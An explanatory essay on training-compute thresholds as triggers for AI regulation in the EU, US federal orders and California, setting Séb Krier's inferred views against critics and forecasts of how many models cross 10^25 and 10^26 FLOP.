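# Séb Krier on compute thresholds as triggers for AI regulation

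## How compute thresholds work and why regulators chose them

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal obligations apply to an AI model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The United States adopted a threshold ten times higher in 2023 and dropped it in 2025.

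Any law on advanced AI has to define which models it covers, usually before anyone has tested them. People disagree about whether a count of operations is a sensible way to do this. Séb Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind and publishes in a personal capacity, has views relevant to this dispute from his writing on how governments should handle advanced AI. His views are easier to judge alongside the details of the laws, which use the same unit but differ in other ways.

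### Counting the operations

A language model consists of a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software shows the model text in fragments called tokens, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. Each parameter costs about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the software works out the correction. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

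training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both figures. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 4.05 × 10^11 times 1.56 × 10^13 comes to roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That put the model well above the EU's line and well below the American one, which was still in force that summer. (Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token. For those, the active parameters are the ones to count.)

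The same total can also be calculated from the hardware used. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both this hardware-based approach and a parameter-based one, which is the formula above. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper with the same main title, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Llama's training would have kept about 200,000 of these chips busy for a week at full speed, which real training runs never reach. Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two estimates as one way to check what a developer declares.

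Neither method determines which work counts toward the total. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on narrower data and train it with feedback on its answers. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, an explanatory passage, includes all such work before deployment, as well as the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training. They pointed out that the research linking compute to performance concerned pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the total. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so including that work would mean recounting each time. Yet Heim and Koessler acknowledged that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

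A year later, Erben, Heim and colleagues gave nearly the opposite advice. They recommended counting by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, with specific exclusions. They conceded that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that also defends thresholds, notes that no agreed standard for measuring training compute exists. Heim and Koessler thought the details of counting were not critical, since the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for a model several times over a threshold, but when a model is close to one, the counting rule determines whether its developer has any duties.

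### What the laws attach to the number

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere. Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, summarised its two triggers as 10^26 operations for general-purpose models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The biology threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised biology model can be worrying at a much smaller scale. A company above either threshold had to report to the government on training under way or planned, on how it protected the model's weights (the file of trained parameters) from theft, and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, as Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*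 recounts.

The EU has two compute thresholds with different legal standing. The lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Compute is only an indication at this level, so an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still count as general-purpose, while a model that took 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech does not.

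Article 51 of the Act sets the 10^25 line. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the line has "high impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore classifies it as a model "with systemic risk". Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes how a provider can contest the presumption. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can arise before training ends. With the notification, it may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model remains classified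 as presenting systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only on new grounds.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make a change necessary. It would use a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block but do not draft. Heim and Koessler give reasons to move the threshold in either direction. One reason to lower it is that developers learn to get more from the same compute. Reasons to raise it are that models above it may turn out to be harmless and that cheaper compute allows ever smaller companies to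 reach it.

The EU has faced pressure to raise its threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms and that the Commission would brief member states on an update that September. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change and that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months. That fits poorly with the advice of Erben and colleagues, who would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25,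 and no report of a later change has appeared.

The obligations tied to the threshold had applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers only on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

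California adopted the federal threshold of 10^26 operations after Washington had dropped it. The governor vetoed an earlier state bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report with each release and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This revenue test adds an element of entity-based regulation, in which rules apply to a company rather than a single model.

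The federal government returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with a capability threshold, a trigger that depends on what a model can do in tests, regardless of how much compute went into it. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

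The consequences are lighter than in Europe. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). The choice of trigger also affects who can tell whether a model meets it. Anyone can use Meta's two published figures to work out whether Llama is above 10^25, but outsiders can't check a model against a classified test, and its developer has to ask for the result.

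### The case for compute

The Commission argued in its 2025 guidelines that general-purpose models do so many things that no precise list of capabilities could define them. It used compute instead because compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number that a provider can estimate fairly easily. The Commission called compute "an imperfect proxy" and said it might change its approach as the technology evolves.

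Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, go further and argue that compute is the most suitable measure available for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention. They start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and more capable models can do more harm. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and people rely more on a capable model, so its failures do more damage.

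According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a model's error falls smoothly as training compute increases, but compute predicts performance on real tasks much less well. During GPT-3's development, OpenAI's early models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and the ability then appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way the tests are scored. Either way, high compute suggests that a model is probably powerful but doesn't show what it can do.

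Compute is appealing largely because it gives early warning. A developer has to plan the compute for a large run when it secures the chips, so a regulator can learn that a model will cross the threshold before there is anything to test, whereas a capability evaluation needs a working model. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and direct estimates of risk are better guides to danger, but reject both as a first filter because they are much harder to carry out, especially early on. The choice between compute and these alternatives probably depends mainly on how much accuracy is worth giving up for early warning.

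Heim and Koessler also argue that compute thresholds are hard to game, since a developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker, and so less risky, model. This protection erodes as algorithms become more efficient and developers get more capability from the same amount of training compute. Heim and Koessler expected the erosion to be gradual.

Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Practice in Europe lags behind. An open letter of November 2026, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), complains that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

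Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. In 2024 Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run at each of the two thresholds. He assumed Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour, each achieving 40% of about 2,000 trillion operations per second, so that 10^26 FLOP would take 34.7 million chip-hours, or $69.4 million. He added 50% for failed runs and bugs, which gave about $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gave a higher figure for a run at the EU's threshold, tens of millions of euros. Both estimates are based on 2024 hardware and prices. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more models than it had planned for, because very few companies had spent $100 million on one run but many had spent $10 million.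 The tens of models that Bertuzzi wrote about two years later suggest that this prediction was right.

Heim and Koessler also warn that compute is a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They therefore argue that crossing a threshold should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should determine which safeguards a model needs. They would let a regulator impose precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as it can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

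Order 14110 stayed within those bounds because it required only information. The AI Act goes somewhat further, because its duty to mitigate systemic risk begins at 10^25 FLOP, before any regulator has examined the model. What the provider must do, however, depends on the risks it finds in its own assessment.

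## What Krier has said and what his wider views imply

Krier worked on AI regulation in the UK government before he moved to Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of model that compute thresholds cover. When the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applied to only three or four models, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare, Google's Gemini Ultra was one of them.

Krier has made no known statement on compute thresholds, including those in the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047. His views on them can only be inferred from his essays on other subjects, and careful readers could reach different conclusions.

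While the AI Act was still a draft, Krier's employer, Google (2023), said that compute, training data and the number of users were unsuitable criteria for thresholds. It wanted the rules on general-purpose AI to cover only systems used in high-risk applications, with a separate code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. But this was a company's position on a draft law, and Krier publishes in a personal capacity.

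*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* has a slightly closer connection to Krier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, produced it with writers from AI Policy Perspectives, a newsletter by Google DeepMind staff. The article concludes that compute is an increasingly unreliable proxy for capability but still has advantages that many alternatives lack. The newsletter directory Reletter lists Krier as one of several people who write for AI Policy Perspectives, but that isn't enough to attribute the article's conclusion to him.

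### Products and groups of agents

Under his own name, Krier has written mostly about how AI systems will be organised. In December 2025, the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted five of his short points, which he introduced as "half-baked thoughts". He thinks it is probably wrong to expect one model to do all the work and come up with all the innovations. He says this "single genius model" picture overlooks the cost of running models and the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. He also thinks that people overrate individual intelligence and that most innovations come from cooperation within organisations and competition between them, although he adds that smarter agents are still better.

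Two of the other points follow from this. Krier expects a good deal of further progress from models, but thinks progress depends more on how people organise them. Once many agents work together, their rules, the rewards and punishments for their behaviour, and the ways they settle conflicts start to matter.

Krier's last point is that most of the value of AI will come from products rather than models. A model supplies "cognitive raw power", which a product adapts to the needs of a particular group of users. His example is the software programmers use to write code, and he says many of these programs are already essentially multi-agent systems.

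Krier's longest statement of his position is *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He expects training runs to keep getting larger, but thinks it is a mistake to assume that they will end in a single AGI that does every economically valuable task. Because running a very general model for every specialised job is expensive, he expects developers to compress their general models, distil them (train smaller models to imitate them) and tune them for particular uses. The result would be a "vast ecology" of agents, services and robots, some more general than others. He compares imagining AGI as one entity to talking about "Finance" as a single thing.

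*Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper Krier co-authored in December 2025, applies the idea to safety. It concerns the possibility that general capability arises from a group of agents, each less capable than the group.

Of these claims, the one that matters most for thresholds is that a group of agents can do things its members can't. The claim about where AI's value comes from matters less, because the danger mostly comes from elsewhere. An assistant for filling in spreadsheets could earn billions and harm nobody, while a model that could explain how to make a pathogen would be dangerous even in a bare chat window. The argument about running costs is about what most AI systems will look like, but the laws are aimed at the few most capable ones.

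### From groups of agents to a missed threshold

The argument that follows is an inference from Krier's views, and he is not known to have made it.

Compute thresholds apply to individual models, but on Krier's account people will deal with systems made up of models, the tools they can use and the rules by which they divide the work. After training, developers can link several models together or add scaffolding, which is the software, tools and instructions around a model. This may make the system much more capable without adding to any model's training compute, because the extra computation takes place when the system runs. Training thresholds do not count this inference compute, so a system can keep improving without any model in it crossing the threshold.

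Suppose a firm links 20 general-purpose models, each trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and each good at a different kind of task. Each model is at half the EU's threshold, so the AI Act doesn't presume that any of them has high-impact capabilities. Training all 20 took 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold. That total doesn't measure what the group can do, and 20 mediocre models may well make a mediocre system. But even if the group were excellent, the presumption wouldn't apply to it.

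There is good evidence that a system can do much more than its underlying model alone. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's Claude model access to external tools and databases and makes it a far better programmer without further training. OpenAI's o3 model also does significantly better with tools. Both examples involve a single strong model, however. They show that training compute understates what a model can do with tools, which is a problem even for models above the threshold.

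The evidence is weaker that a group of models below a threshold could match one above it. Krier presents his December points as opinions. He cites AI Village, a public project where several AI agents work on tasks together, as an example of the gains from organising models better, but adds that it highlights the many ways in which models fail. His remark that smarter agents are better also suggests that organisation is not a substitute for strong models. If a well-organised group of strong models beats a well-organised group of weak ones, the most capable systems will still tend to contain models that took a lot of compute to train.

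Others have openly drawn the conclusion about regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), point out that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, and that their risks increasingly come from the scaffolding and the computing power used to run them. They call model-based regulation "a decidedly suboptimal regulatory target".

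The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but this only partly solves the problem because it designates them one at a time. If 20 models from several companies are dangerous only in combination, it is unclear which provider should have the duties, and the firm that combined them may not have trained any of them. Krier mentions a version of this problem. He thinks existing law already forbids most of the harmful things an agent could help with, but he lists the division of responsibility along the "value chain" among the things that may need updating.

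Compute thresholds may still be useful. Krier's ecology of agents includes large models, and he writes that many of the specialised agents may descend from "a few common foundational ancestors". These ancestors would come from the ever-larger training runs he expects, so they would be the models most likely to cross a compute threshold. By examining a handful of them, a regulator would learn something about thousands of descendants. For instance, if an ancestor can provide detailed information about pathogens, the agents derived from it may be able to provide some of it too. On this reading, a compute threshold is an easy way to find the models most worth inspecting.

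That is close to Heim and Koessler's recommendation to use compute as a first filter. Epoch AI starts from a more critical position but reaches a similar conclusion. It suggests that compute could be used to identify models that deserve scrutiny without trying to predict exactly how capable they are, and it expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute.

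The inference from Krier's views therefore applies only to dangerous systems that the compute threshold misses, not to harmless models that it burdens. How serious the misses are depends on how much capability a system's builders add after training. If they add little, inspecting the models it was built from will reveal most of what matters, but if they add a lot, someone also has to inspect the finished systems, and a number fixed at the end of training can't be used to identify which ones. Epoch AI's proposed remedies include testing models more broadly and setting rules for particular applications or whole organisations, any of which would reduce reliance on the compute figure.

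### The state as guarantor

Krier's views on government point partly in a different direction. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* takes its name from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately. Usually it is neither, because the parties have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce the deal. These transaction costs are why governments step in with general rules. Krier thinks AI agents could cut the costs so far that many such rules would become unnecessary. Each person would have an agent that negotiated constantly in the background, based on their preferences.

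One of his examples is his old neighbourhood in London, where residents unhappy about traffic got cars essentially banned from driving through at certain times. This annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. He suggests that with agents, a taxi could pay a fee to cut through, based on how much the residents minded, while an ambulance would go through free. The ban treated all these journeys alike because there was no easy way to find out which ones mattered.

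Someone who thinks this way about streets might well dislike compute thresholds. A threshold is a fixed line too. It sorts general-purpose models by a count of operations, which is a very crude measure, and puts the same label on every model above the line, whether the model is good at finding software flaws or at writing poetry. Krier complains of "clumsy, one-size-fits-all rules" that special interests learn to exploit. He also draws on Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that central planners can't possess knowledge scattered among millions of people, and on James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, about governments that rely on crude categories and miss what people on the spot know.

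But the traffic example is a poor guide to the risks these laws address. Residents know roughly how much the noise and fumes bother them, so their agents can price a taxi's journey. Nobody knows in advance what an untested model might enable, and many of the people it could harm would not know they had anything to negotiate.

Krier accepts this limit, at least for the worst cases. A person who intends to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with", he writes, and the agents he imagines could do little to stop such a person. He sees protection from violence as the state's first job. He wants the state to give up central planning and become a "framework guarantor" that enforces contracts, protects basic rights and prohibits actions that create catastrophic risks, such as man-made pandemics. He rejects both a government monopoly over AI laboratories and the idea of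 doing without the state.

This exception covers much of what compute thresholds are for, so a supporter of thresholds could accept nearly everything he writes about traffic, noise and building permits. His worst case is a "recipe for ruin", a discovery that would let one person threaten civilisation. A single capable model might be enough to supply it, which is a reason to pay attention to single models.

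The essay leaves open how the state would learn of such a danger in time. Krier describes the control of agents as a set of nested dolls. The outermost doll is the law, which forbids agents to help their users commit fraud, attack a hospital's computers or obtain materials for a bioweapon. Inside it are the companies that offer agents. Each sets its own terms, and customers who dislike them can go elsewhere. The innermost doll is the individual, who tunes the agent to their own preferences. Nearly all of this governs conduct. A law against helping to make a bioweapon takes effect when somebody asks for help or gives it, whereas a compute threshold puts duties on a developer earlier, possibly before the model exists.

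The two kinds of rule can coexist, and a state that prohibits catastrophic acts would benefit from knowing early who is building the most capable models. Order 14110 required little more than that information, so it would fit Krier's guarantor state fairly well. The AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk fits less easily, because it requires a developer to act before anyone has broken a rule about conduct. Krier might accept that duty for catastrophic risks and object to it for lesser ones, but his essay doesn't settle the question.

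He also has a reason to worry less than others about faulty models. He argues that with a single, centralised AGI, a failure of alignment (the effort to make an AI system pursue the aims people want it to) would be catastrophic. Millions of separate relationships between users and agents would instead be "a massive parallel experiment" from which society could learn, as users abandoned the agents that served them badly. This works only to the extent that agents fail independently. If most agents descend from a few ancestors, a flaw in one ancestor could appear in a very large number of agents at once, and switching to a competitor wouldn't help a user whose new agent had the same ancestor. Krier's own account of where agents come from is therefore a reason to examine the ancestors with special care.

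Krier's optimism about better government suggests that compute thresholds should be temporary. He expects AI to make monitoring, auditing and verification far cheaper, and wants governments to automate many of these tasks. If he is right, measuring compute will lose much of its cost advantage over capability tests. Regulators will then be able to test more models directly, although compute would still give earlier warning.

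### Whether the agents have to trade

All of this assumes that advanced AI will consist of many separate agents. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to this assumption. The two halves of a brain work together without negotiating because they belong to one mind, and the parts of an advanced AI system might do the same. If one developer runs thousands of copies of a model to pursue a single goal, the copies have nothing to bargain over, and calling them an economy would be misleading.

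Coase's earlier work gives the objection some support. He asked why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well, and answered that bargaining has costs, which a firm avoids by giving employees instructions. AI might lower the cost of bargaining, as Krier hopes, but it might also lower the cost of giving instructions. Whether AI agents end up resembling a market or one enormous firm would depend partly on which cost falls faster, and nobody knows that yet.

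Krier gives two reasons for expecting a market. The first is that very general models are expensive to run, which pushes developers towards specialised ones. That is plausible for everyday services, where a small saving on each request adds up, but it wouldn't deter a company or government that badly wanted one integrated system and could pay for it. The second reason, that agents will work for different people, seems stronger. A resident's agent and a delivery company's agent serve different interests, even if the same model runs both, so they have a reason to bargain that the halves of a brain lack.

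The dispute matters less for compute thresholds than one might expect, because a threshold takes no account of whether agents trade with each other or follow a common plan. A thousand copies of one model legally have the same training compute as a single copy, because the developer trained the model only once. If the model is above the threshold, its provider has duties either way, and if it is below, a tightly coordinated team of copies can escape those duties as easily as a loose market of different agents. The threshold would work better if developers achieved integration by training one much larger model, since that compute would count. Its effectiveness depends on how much capability comes from training and how much from running the system.

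The objection is more serious for Krier's hopes for the market. Competition can discipline agents when users are able to switch between them, but not a thousand copies working for their own developer, because they have no customers to lose. A regulator could, however, place duties on the one identifiable company behind those copies far more easily than on many scattered agents.

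## Whether training compute still identifies the models that matter

A compute threshold helps a regulator find the most capable models, or the models from which Krier's many agents derive, only if those models also took the most computation to train. Some critics think the thresholds in the laws were arbitrary from the start, while others think they made sense for a year or two and are now becoming less useful.

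### The choice of number

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) complains that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the AI company Cohere's research lab. She accepts that some risks grow with scale: larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more rare items from their training data, which can leak private information. But these problems already appear in models far below either threshold, and when she wrote, no released model had reached 10^26. The thresholds were therefore a bet that training with more compute would bring new dangers. Hooker thinks researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

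She also shows that bigger models often perform worse than smaller ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Llama-3 8B beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. But parameters are only one factor in training compute, and developers often train small models on a great deal of text. The smaller models in these pairs also came out later, so the comparison mostly shows that training methods improved. That improvement is a reason to expect any compute threshold to become less useful over time.

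Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) separates the assumption that compute indicates capability from the assumption that capability indicates risk. Doctors can use a threshold for low birth weight because the link between weight and harm is direct and well established. For an AI model, the risk also depends on the training data, the setting in which people use it and the developer's safety work. Cohere worries that developers will design models to avoid the threshold, and that regulators will examine harmless large models while neglecting the harms of existing models.

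Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which appeared soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, concedes much of this, including that thresholds do little about racial bias or fake sexual images and that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. It defends them for the narrower purpose of catching abilities that no model has yet but the next generation might, such as giving an amateur real help with a bioweapon. Those abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because the leading language models have consistently been the ones that used the most. The threshold would be a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler recommend, and restrictions would come only after tests. Without a threshold, every new model would need expensive tests, which Google could afford but a start-up could not. The article considers the obvious alternatives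 worse. The number of users, for example, is a weaker indicator of performance and isn't known until after release.

This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. If crossing the threshold leads only to tests, setting it slightly wrong wastes some money, and the regulator can raise it once a generation of models has turned out harmless. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, because nobody has to test it.

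ESM3, a model for designing proteins, may be an example. It took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because the Act's criteria mention biological sequences. Order 14110 would have covered such a model automatically, since its threshold for biology models was 10^23 FLOP. A lower threshold would therefore have been enough to cover ESM3, so the case supports Hooker's criticism of the chosen thresholds more than her criticism of compute as a measure.

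### Falling compute requirements

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, raised a different objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional in 2024. Like Krier, he drew on *Seeing Like a State*. He argued that counting operations makes AI legible to officials, but doubted that the measure would last. Banks generally want to grow even though American banking law sets stricter rules for larger ones, whereas AI developers have to pay for compute and would use less of it if they could get the same result. A threshold gives them one more reason to try. Ball cited a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year after its release, with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters.

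Suppose a developer needs 10^26 FLOP today to reach a dangerous level of capability, and better methods cut the requirement to a third every year. After three years, the requirement would be 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A new model with the same capability would then be below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

The true rate may be much higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho reviews the research and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to the same 10^26 capability.

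| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time to reach the EU's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end) | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10× (best guess) | 10^25 | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 50× (high end) | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Ho's best guess is that after three years, reaching the capability takes only 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. That much compute costs about $100,000 at the prices Clark used in 2024.

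Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Researchers mostly look for models that reach the same score with less compute over time, but few such models have a known compute figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after allowing for cheaper hardware, though progress in training may differ. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets sixtyfold from a weighted average, while Ho's table lists that author's median estimate as sixteenfold.

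Small developers may also benefit less than these averages suggest. In experiments Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If improvements help mainly in large training runs, a start-up with little compute can't get the full gain. The same experiments imply progress of only 2.23-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, although that involves extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Even at that rate, three years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given capability from 10^26 to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold.

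A fixed threshold still works almost as well for noticing a dangerous ability when it first appears, since the first model to have it will probably still be large. But regulators who also want to supervise later models with the same ability can't rely on a fixed threshold for more than a few years. Transformer deliberately leaves that problem aside.

### Compute spent after pre-training

The first dangerous model is now less certain to be a large one. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that works through a question at length before answering. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and software rewards successful attempts. The new methods cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). As an illustration,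 Epoch AI compares spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training under the old methods with spending $20 million and $2 million under the new ones.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably trained with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT model had used less compute than the one before it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but labels the figure low-precision. If both estimates are about right, GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, was below the 10^26 threshold that California adopted in September 2025.

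Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Compute for reasoning training had been growing by as much as tenfold every four months, but from a small base. Once reasoning made up much of total training compute, further growth would require larger budgets, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra led the organisation's capability index in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but one can't tell from a high score how much compute went into a model.

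Small reasoning models are a clearer failure of the threshold. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini each took less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to train. Yet *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that o3-mini matched the full-size o1, a recent leading model, in mathematics and coding just a few months later. Skill at coding is useful for cyberattacks.

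The new methods also make compute harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer who restarts training from an earlier point after a failure should count the failed stretch twice, and what "training" means for a model that keeps learning after release. They also imagine a model above the threshold that helps discover a more efficient design, and ask whether a new model trained with that design, but below the threshold, should count as above it.

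Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it imitated, its "teacher", with 3% of the compute. The usual compute figure for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. But distillation alone doesn't make a model more capable than its teacher, which is normally larger and which a regulator may already have inspected. That is less reassuring if the teacher comes from a country outside the regulator's jurisdiction, or if the distilled model lacks its teacher's safeguards.

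Inference compute is the hardest to include, because a reasoning model often does better when it has longer to work. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b set how much training and inference compute each count. If they are equal, ten times as much inference makes up for a tenfold cut in training. A developer knows the training compute by the time it releases a model, but customers decide how long to run it. A regulator would have to assume some maximum for inference, and a user with more chips could exceed it.

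The EU's power to designate models below the threshold is meant for such cases. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission has too few staff to examine every general-purpose model. He thinks regulators have implicitly relied on knowing the few companies at the frontier. If cheaper methods let more companies reach it, that knowledge will no longer be enough.

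### How many models cross the line

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models a threshold would catch. They expected the compute the world devotes to AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes based on past data, in which each size class gets about ten times as much compute in total as the class of models a tenth as large. They then drew models at random until each class had used up its share, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the actual counts all fell within its 90% intervals.

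By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. The figures for fixed thresholds are running totals, but the difference between the medians for 2027 and 2028 suggests about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028 alone, roughly three times as many as the moving threshold would catch.

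The forecast has held up reasonably well so far. Epoch AI's latest count, to mid-2025, includes 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that may also exceed it. Kumar and Manning predicted 32 to 64 by the end of that year. Their median for the end of 2026 is 77, up 32 in a year, which is consistent with Bertuzzi's report that tens of models were about to cross the threshold. They also expect 24 models above 10^26 by then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80.

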